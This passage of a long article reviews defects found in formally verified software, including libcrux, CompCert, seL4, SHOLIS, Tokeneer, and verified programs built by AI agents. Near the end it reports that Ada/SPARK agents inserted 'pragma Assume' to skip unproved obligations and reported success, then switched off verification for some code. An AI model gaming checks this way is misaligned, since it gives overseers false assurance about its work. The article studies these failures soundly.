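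The second error is in encryption. The standard computes part of the ciphertext as

v = NTT⁻¹(t̂ ∘ ŷ) + e₂ + μ

where t̂ comes from the public key, ŷ and e₂ are random, and μ encodes the message. NTT⁻¹ turns the product back into ordinary coefficients so that the program can add the other two terms, which are already in that form. The specification left out NTT⁻¹ and added transformed numbers to ordinary coefficients, which gives a meaningless result. The Rust code included the step, and so did the programmer's comment in English. The formal postcondition attached to the code had the same mistake as the specification.

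Both errors had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024. They remained because the build settings had F* admit the module that links the code to the specification, which means accepting its proofs without checking them.

Trying to complete the proof would have revealed the errors in the specification, because the code did not meet it and the proof would have failed. Symbolic Software is therefore mistaken in arguing that a complete proof would only have shown that the code met the wrong specification. Running the specification on the official test vectors, as Ho and colleagues do, would also have revealed the errors. Cryspen ran test vectors only on the code, which passed because it was correct.

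The error in the proof concerns serialization, the conversion between numbers and bytes. One function reads 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, from a list of bytes. A lemma in its proof stated that every number it returns fits into a single bit. A developer had apparently copied the lemma from the function for 1-bit numbers and forgotten to change the 1. The code was correct, and the final statement that users would read correctly gave 12 bits, but the proof of that statement relied on the false lemma.

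F* should have rejected the lemma, but the build settings classed the module as slow and skipped its proofs by default. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script that turned on the full check. The project's status page listed the module as verified for correctness, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* had checked little more than the types. The effect was similar to that of IronFleet's build tool, which reported success after the prover had crashed, but in libcrux someone had chosen the setting that skipped the proofs.

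The fourth error is in the proofs for ML-DSA. Modern Intel and AMD processors have instructions, called AVX2, that work on many numbers at once. To reason about code that uses them, Cryspen had to describe what they do, and the description included this definition of multiplication:

```
let i16_mul_32extended (x y: i16): i32 =
  (cast x <: i32) *! (cast x <: i32)
```

The second `cast x` should be `cast y`. As written, the function returns the square of x, so 3 times 5 is 9. The same file contained several axioms about the function, including one saying that multiplying by zero gives zero. Under the definition, 3 times 0 is also 9. The axiom and the definition therefore imply that 9 equals 0, a contradiction from which one can prove anything.

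Symbolic Software concludes that F* would accept incorrect code, but that could have happened only if a later proof had revealed the definition, which the file hides from the automatic solver. The solver can use only the axioms, which describe ordinary multiplication, so a proof that relies on them alone is about the right operation. The processor multiplies correctly whatever the file contains, so this is an error in the environment model, like the mistakes in CompCert's description of register 0 and the x86 flag.

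### The developers' answer

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, the chief research scientist at Cryspen, replied to the first disclosures on 12 February 2026. His earlier team at the French research institute Inria developed HACL*, another verified cryptographic library, with Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Firefox, Linux and libcrux all use code from HACL*. Bhargavan's reply does not address the four errors in specifications and proofs, which Symbolic Software published later.

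In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) accepts much of the general criticism. He writes that verified libraries can have bugs and need as much testing and review as any others, and that some of libcrux has no proof. Users also have to trust the Rust compiler, the system libraries, F* and the tool that translates Rust into F*. He does not claim that the compiled code is safe against timing attacks, and he advises anyone for whom this protection is crucial to talk to Cryspen before using libcrux. Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation to explain such limits more clearly and was clarifying its policy on vulnerability reports.

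He also describes the bugs found in HACL* over nine years of use. The developers generated about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified F* code, and another 1,800 lines of unverified C connect it to different platforms. Twice, they found bugs in the high-level specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, such as mishandled byte order on platforms that the developers did not test. Bhargavan does not say how many, but if these bugs outnumbered the specification bugs, just over 1 percent of the C and assembly code accounted for most of the known bugs.

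The proofs in HACL* were complete, so the code had to follow the specification, and correcting the two specification bugs meant correcting the code too. In libcrux's ML-KEM, the unchecked proof allowed correct code to coexist with a wrong specification for more than a year.

Bhargavan acknowledges two recent bugs in libcrux, one in the substitute for the processor instruction, which he had written himself, and one in Ed25519 key generation. Both were in unverified code. He does not mention hpke-rs. His main factual claim is that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", and he invites reports of any bugs that formal verification should have caught.

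Symbolic Software treats the errors in ML-KEM and ML-DSA as a refutation of Bhargavan's claim about verified code. None of the 13 flaws contradicts that claim if "verified code" means Rust code whose proofs F* has checked. But if the term includes everything that Cryspen's status page listed as verified, the serialization module contradicts the claim, because the module's proof contained a false statement. Users choosing a library would probably have relied on the status page.

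Bhargavan and Symbolic Software also disagree about the facts. Bhargavan writes that the project's documentation carefully records what Cryspen has proved, and that every proposed change has to pass verification again before the developers accept it. The skipped serialization proofs are hard to reconcile with either statement. The repository is public, so anyone can check the build settings.

There is also a dispute about how the reports reached Cryspen, though it does not affect whether the flaws existed. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its GitHub account, and four days later adopted the fixes under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan asks reviewers to report security problems by email and to be patient while the team investigates.

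More flaws in libcrux became public that spring. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41337* (2026) describes one in the AVX2 version of ML-DSA. An attacker who generated a malicious key could make the verifier accept an invalid signature under that key. Cryspen fixed the flaw in version 0.0.9. It is unclear from the notice whether the affected function had a checked proof. If it did, Bhargavan's February claim would no longer hold in any sense.

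Kobeissi has since examined the tool that translates Rust into F*, and argues in *Verification Facade* (2026) that even proofs F* has checked can cover less than they appear to.

### Amazon's library and the limits of a proof

Kobeissi uses the 13 flaws to define five types of failure at the verification boundary. The types describe how what a project proves relates to what it claims, so they do not match a classification by the part that needs repair. Under that classification, the nine flaws in unverified code belong to the shim, the two ML-KEM specification errors to the high-level specification, and the wrong multiplication to the environment model. The serialization error fits none of these categories. A false lemma is normally harmless because the prover rejects it, so the part to repair first is the build configuration that stopped the prover from checking this one.

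Kobeissi then compares Cryspen's libraries with the parts of Amazon's cryptographic library that Amazon and the research company Galois had verified in C and assembly without changing the code. He finds the same types of failure in both projects but differences in how they handled them. He judges this handling by whether a project documents its assumptions systematically, runs the proofs automatically as the code changes and states clearly which parts the proofs cover.

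This comparison comes from one critic and concerns how the two projects manage their proofs, so it does not show that Amazon's code has fewer flaws. Amazon discloses vulnerabilities too, including one in March 2026 for which GCVE (2026) acknowledges an outside researcher, Joshua Rogers. Even so, the practices Kobeissi looks for would have helped with the errors in ML-KEM. The false lemma would have failed at once if Cryspen had run every proof automatically, and users could have learned from a list of admitted modules on the status page that nobody had yet compared the encryption code with its specification.

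### The Wi-Fi handshake

Long before libcrux, cryptographers had seen a system fail even though its proof held. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point. These confirm that both have the network's password and give them a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. In 2005, researchers published a proof that this handshake, as a protocol rather than as implemented in any program, keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of each side.

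In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to break the encryption anyway. When the phone receives the third message, it replies with the fourth and then installs the key (starts using it). If the fourth message gets lost, the access point sends the third again. Many devices then installed the same key again and reset their packet counter to its starting value. The counter supplies the nonces, so the next packets reused old ones. An attacker could cause this just by blocking the fourth message.

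WPA2 encrypts a packet by combining it with a string of bits that depends on the key and the nonce. If two packets p₁ and p₂ share both, they also share the string k, and the attacker sees

c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining the two encrypted packets cancels k and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₂. An attacker who knows or can guess the contents of one packet can then read the other, without ever learning the key.

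The 2005 theorem was still true, since the key stayed secret and each side had correctly identified the other. But the proof's model ended with the agreement on a key and did not include installing it, so the theorem did not cover installing the same key twice. Manufacturers fixed the problem by preventing devices from resetting the packet counter when they receive a key they already use. To rule out the attack in a proof, the researchers would have needed a model with a packet counter and a requirement that no nonce ever repeat under the same key.

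## What the defect records show together and what they miss

Eight searches and defect logs cover the distributed systems, CompCert, seL4, FSCQ and the cryptographic libraries. Counting each fault once, against the part that needed repair, gives these totals:

| Study and software | High-level specification | Environment model | Shim and other unverified code | Tools | Verified code | Who searched, and how |
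|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues: IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Researchers, one of whom had worked on Verdi, by reading, fuzzing and hand-written tests, for over eight months |
| Goldweber and colleagues: six projects | Up to 7 | At least 3 | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Researchers, one of whom had worked on IronFleet, mainly by altering specifications automatically (about three hours on 21 servers for one protocol) |
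| Yang and colleagues: CompCert | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | Outside researchers, by random testing (about six CPU-years on one version) |
| Kang and colleagues: CompCert 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Outside researchers, by proving a stronger theorem, in under two person-months |
| Monniaux and Boulmé: CompCert and extended versions | 0 | At least 2 | At least 6 | 0 | 0 | Researchers, by reviewing everything users have to trust |
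| seL4 release notes: three versions | 0 | Up to 2 | 4 | 0 | At least 1 | Mostly the developers, partly through new proofs |
| Mohan and colleagues: FSCQ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Outside researchers, by simulating crashes after short sequences of operations |
| Kobeissi: libcrux, hpke-rs | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | An auditor with a competing library, by examining code, specifications and build settings |

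Some of these entries depend on judgement. The table lists Verdi's stack overflow under verified code, although Fonseca and colleagues classified it as a shim bug, and it lists Kobeissi's false lemma under tools. The row for Yang and colleagues leaves out a few compiler crashes.

### Where the records agree

None of the eight records contains a case of verified code violating its specification after a working checker had accepted the proof. Verdi, CompCert and seL4 each had at least one fault in verified code, but their specifications did not cover what went wrong: stack memory in Verdi, separately compiled files in CompCert and a cache operation on an unmapped page in seL4.

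Everyone who examined unverified code found faults in it. Their agreement is fairly convincing because they used such different methods, from random testing to proving new theorems. There is often little of this code, and the components in which Fonseca and colleagues found bugs typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base.

### Why pooling the counts would mislead

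The two studies report different shares of specification bugs, mostly because they counted different things. Fonseca and colleagues found 2 specification bugs among 16, or about 13 percent. Kobeissi places 4 of 13 flaws, or 31 percent, in specifications and proofs, but one of the four is the false lemma and another is a wrong description of a processor instruction. Only two, or 15 percent of the 13, are in high-level specifications. With numbers this small, one more fault in either study would change the comparison.

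Adding up all eight rows would put 37 of at least 65 faults, or about 57 percent, in unverified code. Excluding the faults found by Goldweber and colleagues, who searched only specifications, raises the share to 67 percent. The pooled share depends heavily on where people chose to look. If Yang and colleagues had tested CompCert's front end for longer and found ten more bugs there, the share of specification faults would have fallen, even though the specifications were no better. Monniaux and Boulmé also collected faults that were already known, so some could appear twice in the total.

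The search method also affects which faults are found. A fuzzer reports crashes and wrong outputs, so it cannot detect an incomplete specification if the program happens to be right. For example, fuzzing would not have exposed the missing exactly-once requirement in IronFleet. Fuzzing also misses a wrong specification that nobody has checked against the code, as with ML-KEM in libcrux. Finding few specification faults through random testing is therefore almost no evidence that the specifications are good.

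Developers also correct many wrong specifications before anyone else can count them, when a proof fails and they find out why. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for bugs in general: correcting a bug prevents the failure and leaves hardly anything to measure. Audits of released software therefore probably undercount wrong specifications.

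The choice of software introduces another bias. IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar and FSCQ are research prototypes with few users to report problems. CompCert, seL4 and libcrux have real users, but people chose to examine them because they are well known or came with strong claims. Nobody drew a random sample of verified projects, and Fonseca and colleagues, who studied three verified implementations, knew of no earlier study that covered more.

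The biggest gap is that most of these studies count only the faults and leave out the specifications in which searchers found none. Without both numbers, one cannot estimate how often people write faulty specifications. HACL*'s developers, for example, reported two specification bugs in nine years, but that cannot be turned into a rate without knowing how many specifications they wrote and how thoroughly anyone checked them.

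### SHOLIS and the value of proofs about a specification

Industrial projects that log faults during development can fill part of this gap, because their logs include mistakes corrected before release. One of the most detailed logs comes from SHOLIS, a system that shows a naval ship's crew whether helicopters can safely take off and land. It compares sensor readings with stored limits and raises an alarm when conditions exceed them. Praxis Critical Systems wrote the software for the UK Ministry of Defence in a project that began in 1993.

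The engineers turned more than 4,000 requirements in English into a specification of about 300 pages in English and Z, a notation based on logic and set theory. They wrote the program in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language with tools for proving properties of code. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports 330 faults over 19 person-years of work. The count includes any error in the specification, design or code that could have led to a fault in the delivered system.

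*The Value of Verification* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 1999), an earlier account that also counted clerical errors, breaks the faults down by activity. The table below gives the figures for the activities whose main purpose was to find faults. The last column divides the first percentage by the second.

| Activity | Share of faults found | Share of total effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
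| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Integration test | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Unit test | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

The most productive activity was proving properties of the specification itself. The engineers did these proofs mostly by hand, with some help from tools, and none was machine-checked. About 70 percent of the roughly 150 proofs concerned preconditions. In Z, one formula describes both when an operation applies and what it does. A precondition proof shows that, wherever the authors expect the operation to work, at least one result satisfies the formula and all the rules about the system's state.

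Suppose a system stores a level between 0 and 10, and one operation raises it by 1:

```
rule:       0 <= level <= 10
operation:  new_level = level + 1
```

If the authors expect the operation to work at every level, they have to prove that for each level from 0 to 10 there is a new level that satisfies both lines. At level 10 the second line requires 11, which the first forbids, so the proof fails and the authors discover that they never decided what the operation should do at level 10.

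King and colleagues sorted the main faults that the precondition proofs exposed:

| Fault in the specification | Number |
|---|---|
| An operation contradicted itself or a rule about the state | 11 |
| A case was missing | 7 |
| An operation did not do what the requirements asked | 6 |
| The model lacked information about earlier events, such as whether the user had made a selection | 4 |
| An operation left part of the resulting state unspecified | 4 |

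The six operations with the wrong behaviour and the four with unspecified results did not make a proof fail, and an automatic prover would have accepted all ten. In the example, an operation with `new_level = level` would pass the precondition proof at every level, although it never raises anything. The engineers noticed these faults because they had to understand each formula in detail to write the proof, and realised that it did not match what they wanted.

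The development team and a separate verification team both formally reviewed the specification before the proofs began. The proofs then revealed 50 faults. Over the same period, and with similar effort, the verification team wrote about 300 pages of test cases from the same specification and found four faults. This is strong evidence that a careful review can miss many faults. It is weaker evidence about how well test writing finds them, because the test writers' main job was to produce tests, and the people doing the proofs may have reported some faults first.

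If precondition proofs made up 70 percent of 150 proofs and found 75 percent of the 50 faults, the engineers found about 38 faults in 105 proofs, or roughly one fault for every three proofs. This is not the proportion of specifications that were wrong, since one operation could have several faults. But the rate is based on a known number of proofs about a specification that two teams had already reviewed. None of the eight audits comes as close to reporting how much was checked.

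The proofs still missed some specification faults. According to King and colleagues, the faults found in system validation tests often came from the requirements, or from mistakes in translating them into Z, rather than from code that did not match the Z specification. These tests could expose such faults because testers could compare the complete system's behaviour with what users had asked for.

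Code proof mostly found unlikely run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow, after testing had removed many other faults. It also found one significant bug, a path through the program that broke a rule needed for the safety proof. A developer then reproduced the problem by pressing a few buttons. Proof could not cover some device drivers, which had no formal specification, and SPARK could not reason precisely about rounding. Unit tests found faults in two small but critical calculations that depended on rounding.

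All of this comes from one project, described by people who worked on it and their co-writers. They had not analysed how serious the faults were. They also point out that the Z proofs came before the other checks, when more faults were left to find. The ratio of 6.4 therefore overstates the advantage such proofs would have if a team did them last.

### Tokeneer and Paris Metro line 14

In Tokeneer, a later demonstration project for the US National Security Agency, Praxis rewrote part of a system that controls entry to a secure room. The software checks a visitor's smartcard and fingerprint before it unlocks the door. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes a specification of about 100 pages in Z and a core program of 9,939 lines in SPARK. The whole project took 260 person-days, 31 of them on the specification.

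The agency helped review the specification. A few people who knew the application worked with one person fluent in Z, sometimes by phone. An independent company then simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks and found no critical or major failures. It found two minor failures within the agreed scope, both caused by omissions in the user manual. In 2006 Barnes and colleagues reported no defects in the core software since delivery.

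The agency released the code to the public in 2008. That October, Spinellis (2008), in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, reported a likely error after less than an hour's reading. The program keeps a flag, `AuditSystemFault`, which should become true when something goes wrong with the security log. After deleting a log file, it updated the flag like this:

```
AuditSystemFault := AuditSystemFault and not OK;
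```

`OK` is true if the deletion succeeded. With `and`, a successful deletion erases the record of an earlier fault, and a failed deletion goes unrecorded unless the flag was already true. The line should use `or`. The design document required the flag to show whether a critical fault had occurred, but presumably none of the conditions the developers proved about the code expressed this requirement.

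Other people found more. AdaCore's *Tokeneer* lists four defects since delivery, while another count reaches five:

- The `and` in the log code was one.
- A number from a configuration file could overflow before the program checked its range. The original proofs had left out overflow checks, and newer tools exposed the problem. A malformed file could stop the program with the door open.
- One procedure tested the wrong variable. It had no postcondition, so its proof placed no requirement on the result.
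- One function used the wrong variable but happened to work. The developers had hidden it from the SPARK tools because it used a feature that SPARK did not support.
- The last was a branch that could never run, which did no harm.

At least two of these are faults in code that the SPARK tools had analysed, and they survived because no proved condition ruled them out. This can happen even if everyone reads the Z specification correctly, because a project with a careful high-level specification can still attach too few conditions to the individual procedures.

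Researchers later looked for faults in the requirements as well. They wrote a second model of Tokeneer, independently of the first, generated tests from it, and found nine anomalies. In one, the door stays unlocked briefly after an authorised person enters, so someone whose card the system has just rejected can follow them in. Tests derived from the original specification could easily miss this, since they check whether the program follows that specification. Praxis had written its own system tests from a more detailed version of that specification.

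Tokeneer's record is more useful for studying the code than the specification. Barnes and colleagues report the effort spent on each phase but not the faults it exposed, so readers cannot tell from their figures how many mistakes the reviewers or provers corrected in the Z specification.

The same limitation applies to Paris Metro line 14, a driverless line that advocates of formal methods often cite because nobody has reported a fault in its proved software. This record agrees with the audits, which found hardly any faults in proved code. But it does not show how many times the developers corrected the specification, or whether operators avoid situations that the specification handles badly.

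### What exposed the specification faults

People found faults in specifications in several ways, and each way suits some kinds of fault better than others:

- Reading the specification exposed the missing exactly-once requirement in IronFleet. It needs no special tools, but the reviewers of SHOLIS missed at least 50 faults.
- Proving a consequence exposed contradictions and missing cases in SHOLIS. In seL4, the attempt to prove confidentiality showed that the specification left the kernel too much freedom.
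- Reusing the specification in a larger proof exposed the gap in CompCert's theorem about single files. Fonseca and colleagues recommend a related check, which is to verify an application using only the specification of the library beneath it. If the library's specification omits something that the application needs, the proof fails.
- Running the specification on official test vectors would have exposed both ML-KEM errors in libcrux. This works only if the specification can run and someone has independent answers to compare with its results.
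- Altering the specification and rerunning the proof helped Goldweber and colleagues find faults in models of hostile computers.
- Trying to complete the proof of working code exposed 34 missing limits in seL4's specifications, which had demanded too much.
- Testing the complete system against the original requirements exposed faults in SHOLIS that had survived both review and proof.

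## Verified programs built by AI agents

People wrote the specifications behind all of these records. In 2026, developers published several verified programs for which AI agents had written the proofs, and usually the code and the specifications as well. An AI agent is a language model that can run tools, read the results and keep working on its own. People had more say over the specification in some of these projects than in others:

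| Program | Who wrote the specification | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| lean-zip, a compression library | Agents, though a person chose what to prove | No independent review reported |
| Security software in Ada/SPARK | Agents, except for one component | The human supervisor |
| An interpreter for RISC-V processor instructions | Agents | Nobody during development |
| Checkers for the answers of automatic provers | Agents | A person and other agents |
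| Parts of liblzma, a decompression library in C | People had the final say | People |

The most extensive outside test concerns lean-zip. For the others, the main source on faults is the developers themselves.

### How Claude built lean-zip

zlib is a C library that a great many programs use to compress data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Anthropic's language model Claude convert it to Lean. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), a post on the website of Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, describes four steps. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format and of Deflate, the compression method at its core. This version then passed zlib's existing tests. Next came the theorems and their proofs. The fourth step, still unfinished in February 2026, was a faster version with a proof that it gives the same results.

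The post describes the human guidance as minimal, but other accounts give Morrison a larger role. In an interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura recalled that Morrison started with a very complicated prompt. *Why Lean?*, a set of notes based partly on Claude's reading of the code, counts about 660 sessions over two months and credits a human expert with deciding what to prove. Writing the decompressor took 4 sessions, and proving it correct took 25. Neither the post nor the notes mention an independent review of the theorems.

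The main theorem, in simplified notation, is

decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok data, if data has fewer than 1024³ bytes

At every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original without an error, provided the original is smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes).

Accounts differ on the reason for the limit. The post on de Moura's site describes it as a leftover from the proof, because Claude had capped the number of steps the procedure could take and chose a size for which the cap was enough. *Why Lean?* describes it as a deliberate guard against zip bombs, which are small files that expand enormously. Slides from June 2026 on Lean's website show a newer theorem in which the caller sets the maximum output size, which can serve as such a guard. In March, de Moura (2026) had already claimed in *Lean* a proof "For every possible input", although the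 theorem still had the fixed limit.

### What the round trip leaves open

The theorem does not mention the zlib format. These two functions satisfy it for data of any size:

```
compress(data, level) = data
decompress(data)      = ok data
```

They compress nothing and cannot read a zlib file. A pair of functions that does compress data could also satisfy the theorem and still be useless for exchanging files. If both functions handled the bits of each byte in the wrong order, the two mistakes would cancel out, but no other program could open the result.

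The theorem also constrains the decompressor only on files from lean-zip's own compressor. Deflate leaves many choices to the compressor, so the same data has many valid compressed forms. A decompressor could satisfy the theorem and still reject files from every other compressor.

lean-zip has other theorems that narrow the gap. *Why Lean?* describes several:

- The code that reads single bits out of a series of bytes always agrees with a plain list of those bits. This rules out errors of position, and also errors of order if the list itself has the right order.
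- The codes that Deflate assigns to symbols never run out of room, and no code is the beginning of another. Any usable code of this kind has these properties, so they do not single out Deflate.
- The checksum of two pieces of data joined together follows from the checksum of the first piece and the contents of the second. A function that always returns 0 has this property too.
- Raw Deflate and gzip, a related format, have their own round-trip theorems, with the same weakness as the main one.

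None of these requires the decompressor to accept every valid Deflate file. The project spent 25 sessions proving the decompressor correct and has 20,606 lines in its specification files, which suggests that it also has a fuller description of the format. A proof that the code agrees with such a description would rule out the copying functions, but somebody would still have to check the description against the published standard. Senjak (2018), who formalised Deflate in Coq, could not verify the formalisation itself and therefore tested it on a standard collection of files. lean-zip has to rely on zlib's test suite for this check.

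A smaller project has a similar gap. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer describes writing a decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format, and having language models prove four properties of one of its tables. Each row of the table represents a state. It contains a symbol to output, the number of bits to read next, and a number to add to those bits to get the next state. The models proved that

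1. the table has the right number of rows;
2. each symbol has the right number of rows for its probability;
3. every next state exists; and
4. for each symbol in use and each next state, exactly one of the symbol's rows leads there.

The models took about 20 minutes to prove these properties, which a fast decoder relies on. However, none of the properties depends on the order of the rows. In the post's example of a 16-row table, row 2 outputs B and row 3 outputs D. If these two rows were swapped, all four properties would still hold, but the decoder would output D where the file encodes B. The programmer also tested the code on three sample tables from the Zstandard standard, and those tests would reveal a wrong order.

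### The fuzzing of lean-zip

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which a programmer had a Claude agent attack the lean-zip library. The attack exposed the unchecked size in the library's ZIP module, an example of a missing specification. The programmer first removed all theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on compression, decompression and archive extraction, with tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

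In 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code. It found two other faults, both of which start from the unchecked size. A 156-byte file whose header gave the compressed data's size as several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime system, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, it reserves 24 + n bytes, and the extra 24 hold information about the block. The calculation uses 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the header gives the largest possible size, the runtime computes

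24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23

It reserves 23 bytes and then allows a read of up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, so data from the file can overwrite other memory. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least 11 April 2026 and exposed any Lean program that let an outsider choose the size of a read. A fix was pending when the programmer updated the post.

Both faults were in code the proofs did not cover, like the bugs in CompCert's unverified front end. A theorem about the ZIP module could have ruled out the first fault. It could also have required a size check that kept the module from triggering the second, but the runtime would still have needed repair.

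The absence of memory faults is good evidence for Lean as a programming language but little evidence for the theorems. The ZIP module had no theorems, and it had no memory fault of its own either. Lean guards array access in all ordinary code, whether or not anyone has proved the code correct.

The test also does not establish that lean-zip follows the standard format. The post reports no comparison of lean-zip's output with another zlib program's, and a version that read and wrote its own private format might have passed all 105.8 million runs.

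### Security software in Ada/SPARK

In July 2026, Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet described a much larger body of agent-written code in *The Prover Is the Judge*. It consists of about 77,700 lines of Ada, mostly in the provable subset SPARK. The code implements encryption and signature schemes, the protocols that protect web traffic and remote logins, and a chat client that runs without an ordinary operating system. The prover established 49,280 proof obligations, the separate conditions into which it divides its work. People wrote both the code and the specification for one component, a table for looking up stored values, which accounts for 5,039 of the obligations.

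For everything else, the agents started from published standards and wrote the code, the formal conditions, the tests and the hints for the prover. The human supervisor set the direction, compared the specifications with the standards and watched for cheating, but wrote no code, conditions or proof steps. Three of the components together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees. Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable work by hand, based on a single comparison between six hours of supervision and the six weeks a junior developer needed for similar work.

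The number of obligations is a poor guide to what the agents proved. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange function, they proved that the code computes the right result according to a mathematical model. For all the schemes designed to resist quantum computers and all the protocols, they mainly proved that the code never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses a variable without a value, conditions that a program can meet while computing the wrong result.

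That happened with FrodoKEM, a scheme that lets two parties agree on a secret key. It hides a random message in an 8-by-8 grid of numbers and comes in three sizes. The agent's encoding routine put two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size:

| Size | Message | Correct bits per number | Message bits that fit at two per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM-640 | 128 bits | 2 | 128 |
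| FrodoKEM-976 | 192 bits | 3 | 128 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 256 bits | 4 | 128 |

Suppose a message for the middle size begins with three 1s. The first number should encode all three bits, which make 7 in binary. The standard multiplies this by 65,536/2³, or 8,192, to get 57,344. A routine that uses two bits throughout would take only the first two 1s, which make 3, and multiply by 65,536/2², or 16,384, to get 49,152. Both results fit in 16 bits, so the routine doesn't overflow. It also fills the same 64 places in the grid either way, so it stays within the array, and every proof obligation holds.

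The official test vectors for the smallest size also passed, and only those for the larger sizes exposed the fault. Philipp also says that the agent duplicated FrodoKEM code for the different sizes instead of writing it once with the size as a parameter, which is one way a fixed 2 could spread.

The proofs for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, so the agent's misreading was in the code, and no formal statement about the encoding existed. Philipp presents the case as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it is more accurate to call the specification missing. Even a round-trip theorem would have been enough to expose the misreading. The middle size has 2¹⁹² possible messages, but there are only 2¹²⁸ ways to fill the grid at two bits per number, so no decoder could recover every message, and the proof would have failed.

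A round trip would not have exposed the other fault. SSH, the protocol for remote logins, derives each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order:

```
standard:  HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
agent:     HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
```

Here K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange, X is a letter indicating the key's purpose, and `||` joins values together. The agent had swapped H and X. Every proof obligation held, and the opening exchange with OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, appeared to succeed because it doesn't use these keys. The first encrypted packet then failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error, so only a test against independent software could reveal the mistake.

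Philipp lists four situations in which faults escaped proof, but only these two involve a specific fault in the software. In the third, the automatic provers could not prove two true statements, which an agent then proved in Isabelle. The fourth is timing leaks, which proofs about a program's results cannot detect, as with seL4. Philipp's team used two testing tools to look for such leaks and does not describe finding any.

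### Agents that get past the checker

The Ada/SPARK agents also tried to avoid proofs. In the first version of ML-KEM, an agent could not prove some obligations, so it inserted `pragma Assume`, a command that makes the prover accept a statement without proof, and reported success. The supervisor noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this to the agents' instructions. The agents then began to exclude code from verification by switching SPARK off for it. Philipp could not ban that setting because code that talks to the network needs it, so enforcement still depends on the instructions and on human review. In libcrux, developers had chosen build settings that skipped proofs, so there too "verified" code included parts that had not been proved.

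Bugs in the proof checker also matter more when an agent is rewarded for passing a check, because the agent might exploit a bug that CompCert's developers could only have hit by accident. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) published a fix for a kernel bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it requires writing a malicious program that runs alongside the kernel while Lean checks a file. Lean's developers point out that such a program already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted, and that the bug does not affect the separate tool they recommend for checking proofs from a possibly dishonest source. An honest author is very unlikely to trigger the bug, so it casts little doubt on the proofs in lean-zip.

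Automatic provers have a similar problem. Verus, like Dafny, relies on Z3. In November 2026, Philipp had agents build small verified programs that check Z3's results (*Zero-Trust Formal Methods*). Verus uses Z3 to look for a counterexample, a case in which the code violates its specification, and verification succeeds if Z3 reports that none exists. Philipp modified Z3 to back this result with a certificate, a list of small steps that another program can confirm.

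The project found cases in which Z3 and three other solvers wrongly reported that a problem had no solution, a mistake that could let a false proof through. Unlike the crashes and misread messages in IronFleet's build, these are faults in the solvers' reasoning. A fifth solver gave valid proofs, but for a different problem from the one it had received. The project also found faults in three existing programs for checking such answers. However, all 3,726 Z3 answers that Philipp collected from 20 verified Rust packages passed the check.

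### Who checks the agents' specifications

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) generated software with almost no human involvement. They gave their system an English description of 47 RISC-V processor instructions and asked for an interpreter, a program that carries out these instructions in software. Within 30 minutes, agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications, 1,859 lines of verified Rocq, and the surrounding code, and the system translated the verified part into C++. The interpreter passed 265 tests and ran on 98.2 million fuzzing inputs without crashing or hanging.

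Their main example is an instruction that jumps to a new address. The processor takes a number from a register, adds an offset and clears the last bit of the result. The offset is a 12-bit field that can represent negative numbers, so −4 appears as 4,092. The agents' code and one of their theorems both come down to this:

```
code:     new_pc := jalr_target(register + sext_from(12, offset))
theorem:  new_pc  = jalr_target(register + sext_from(12, offset))
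```

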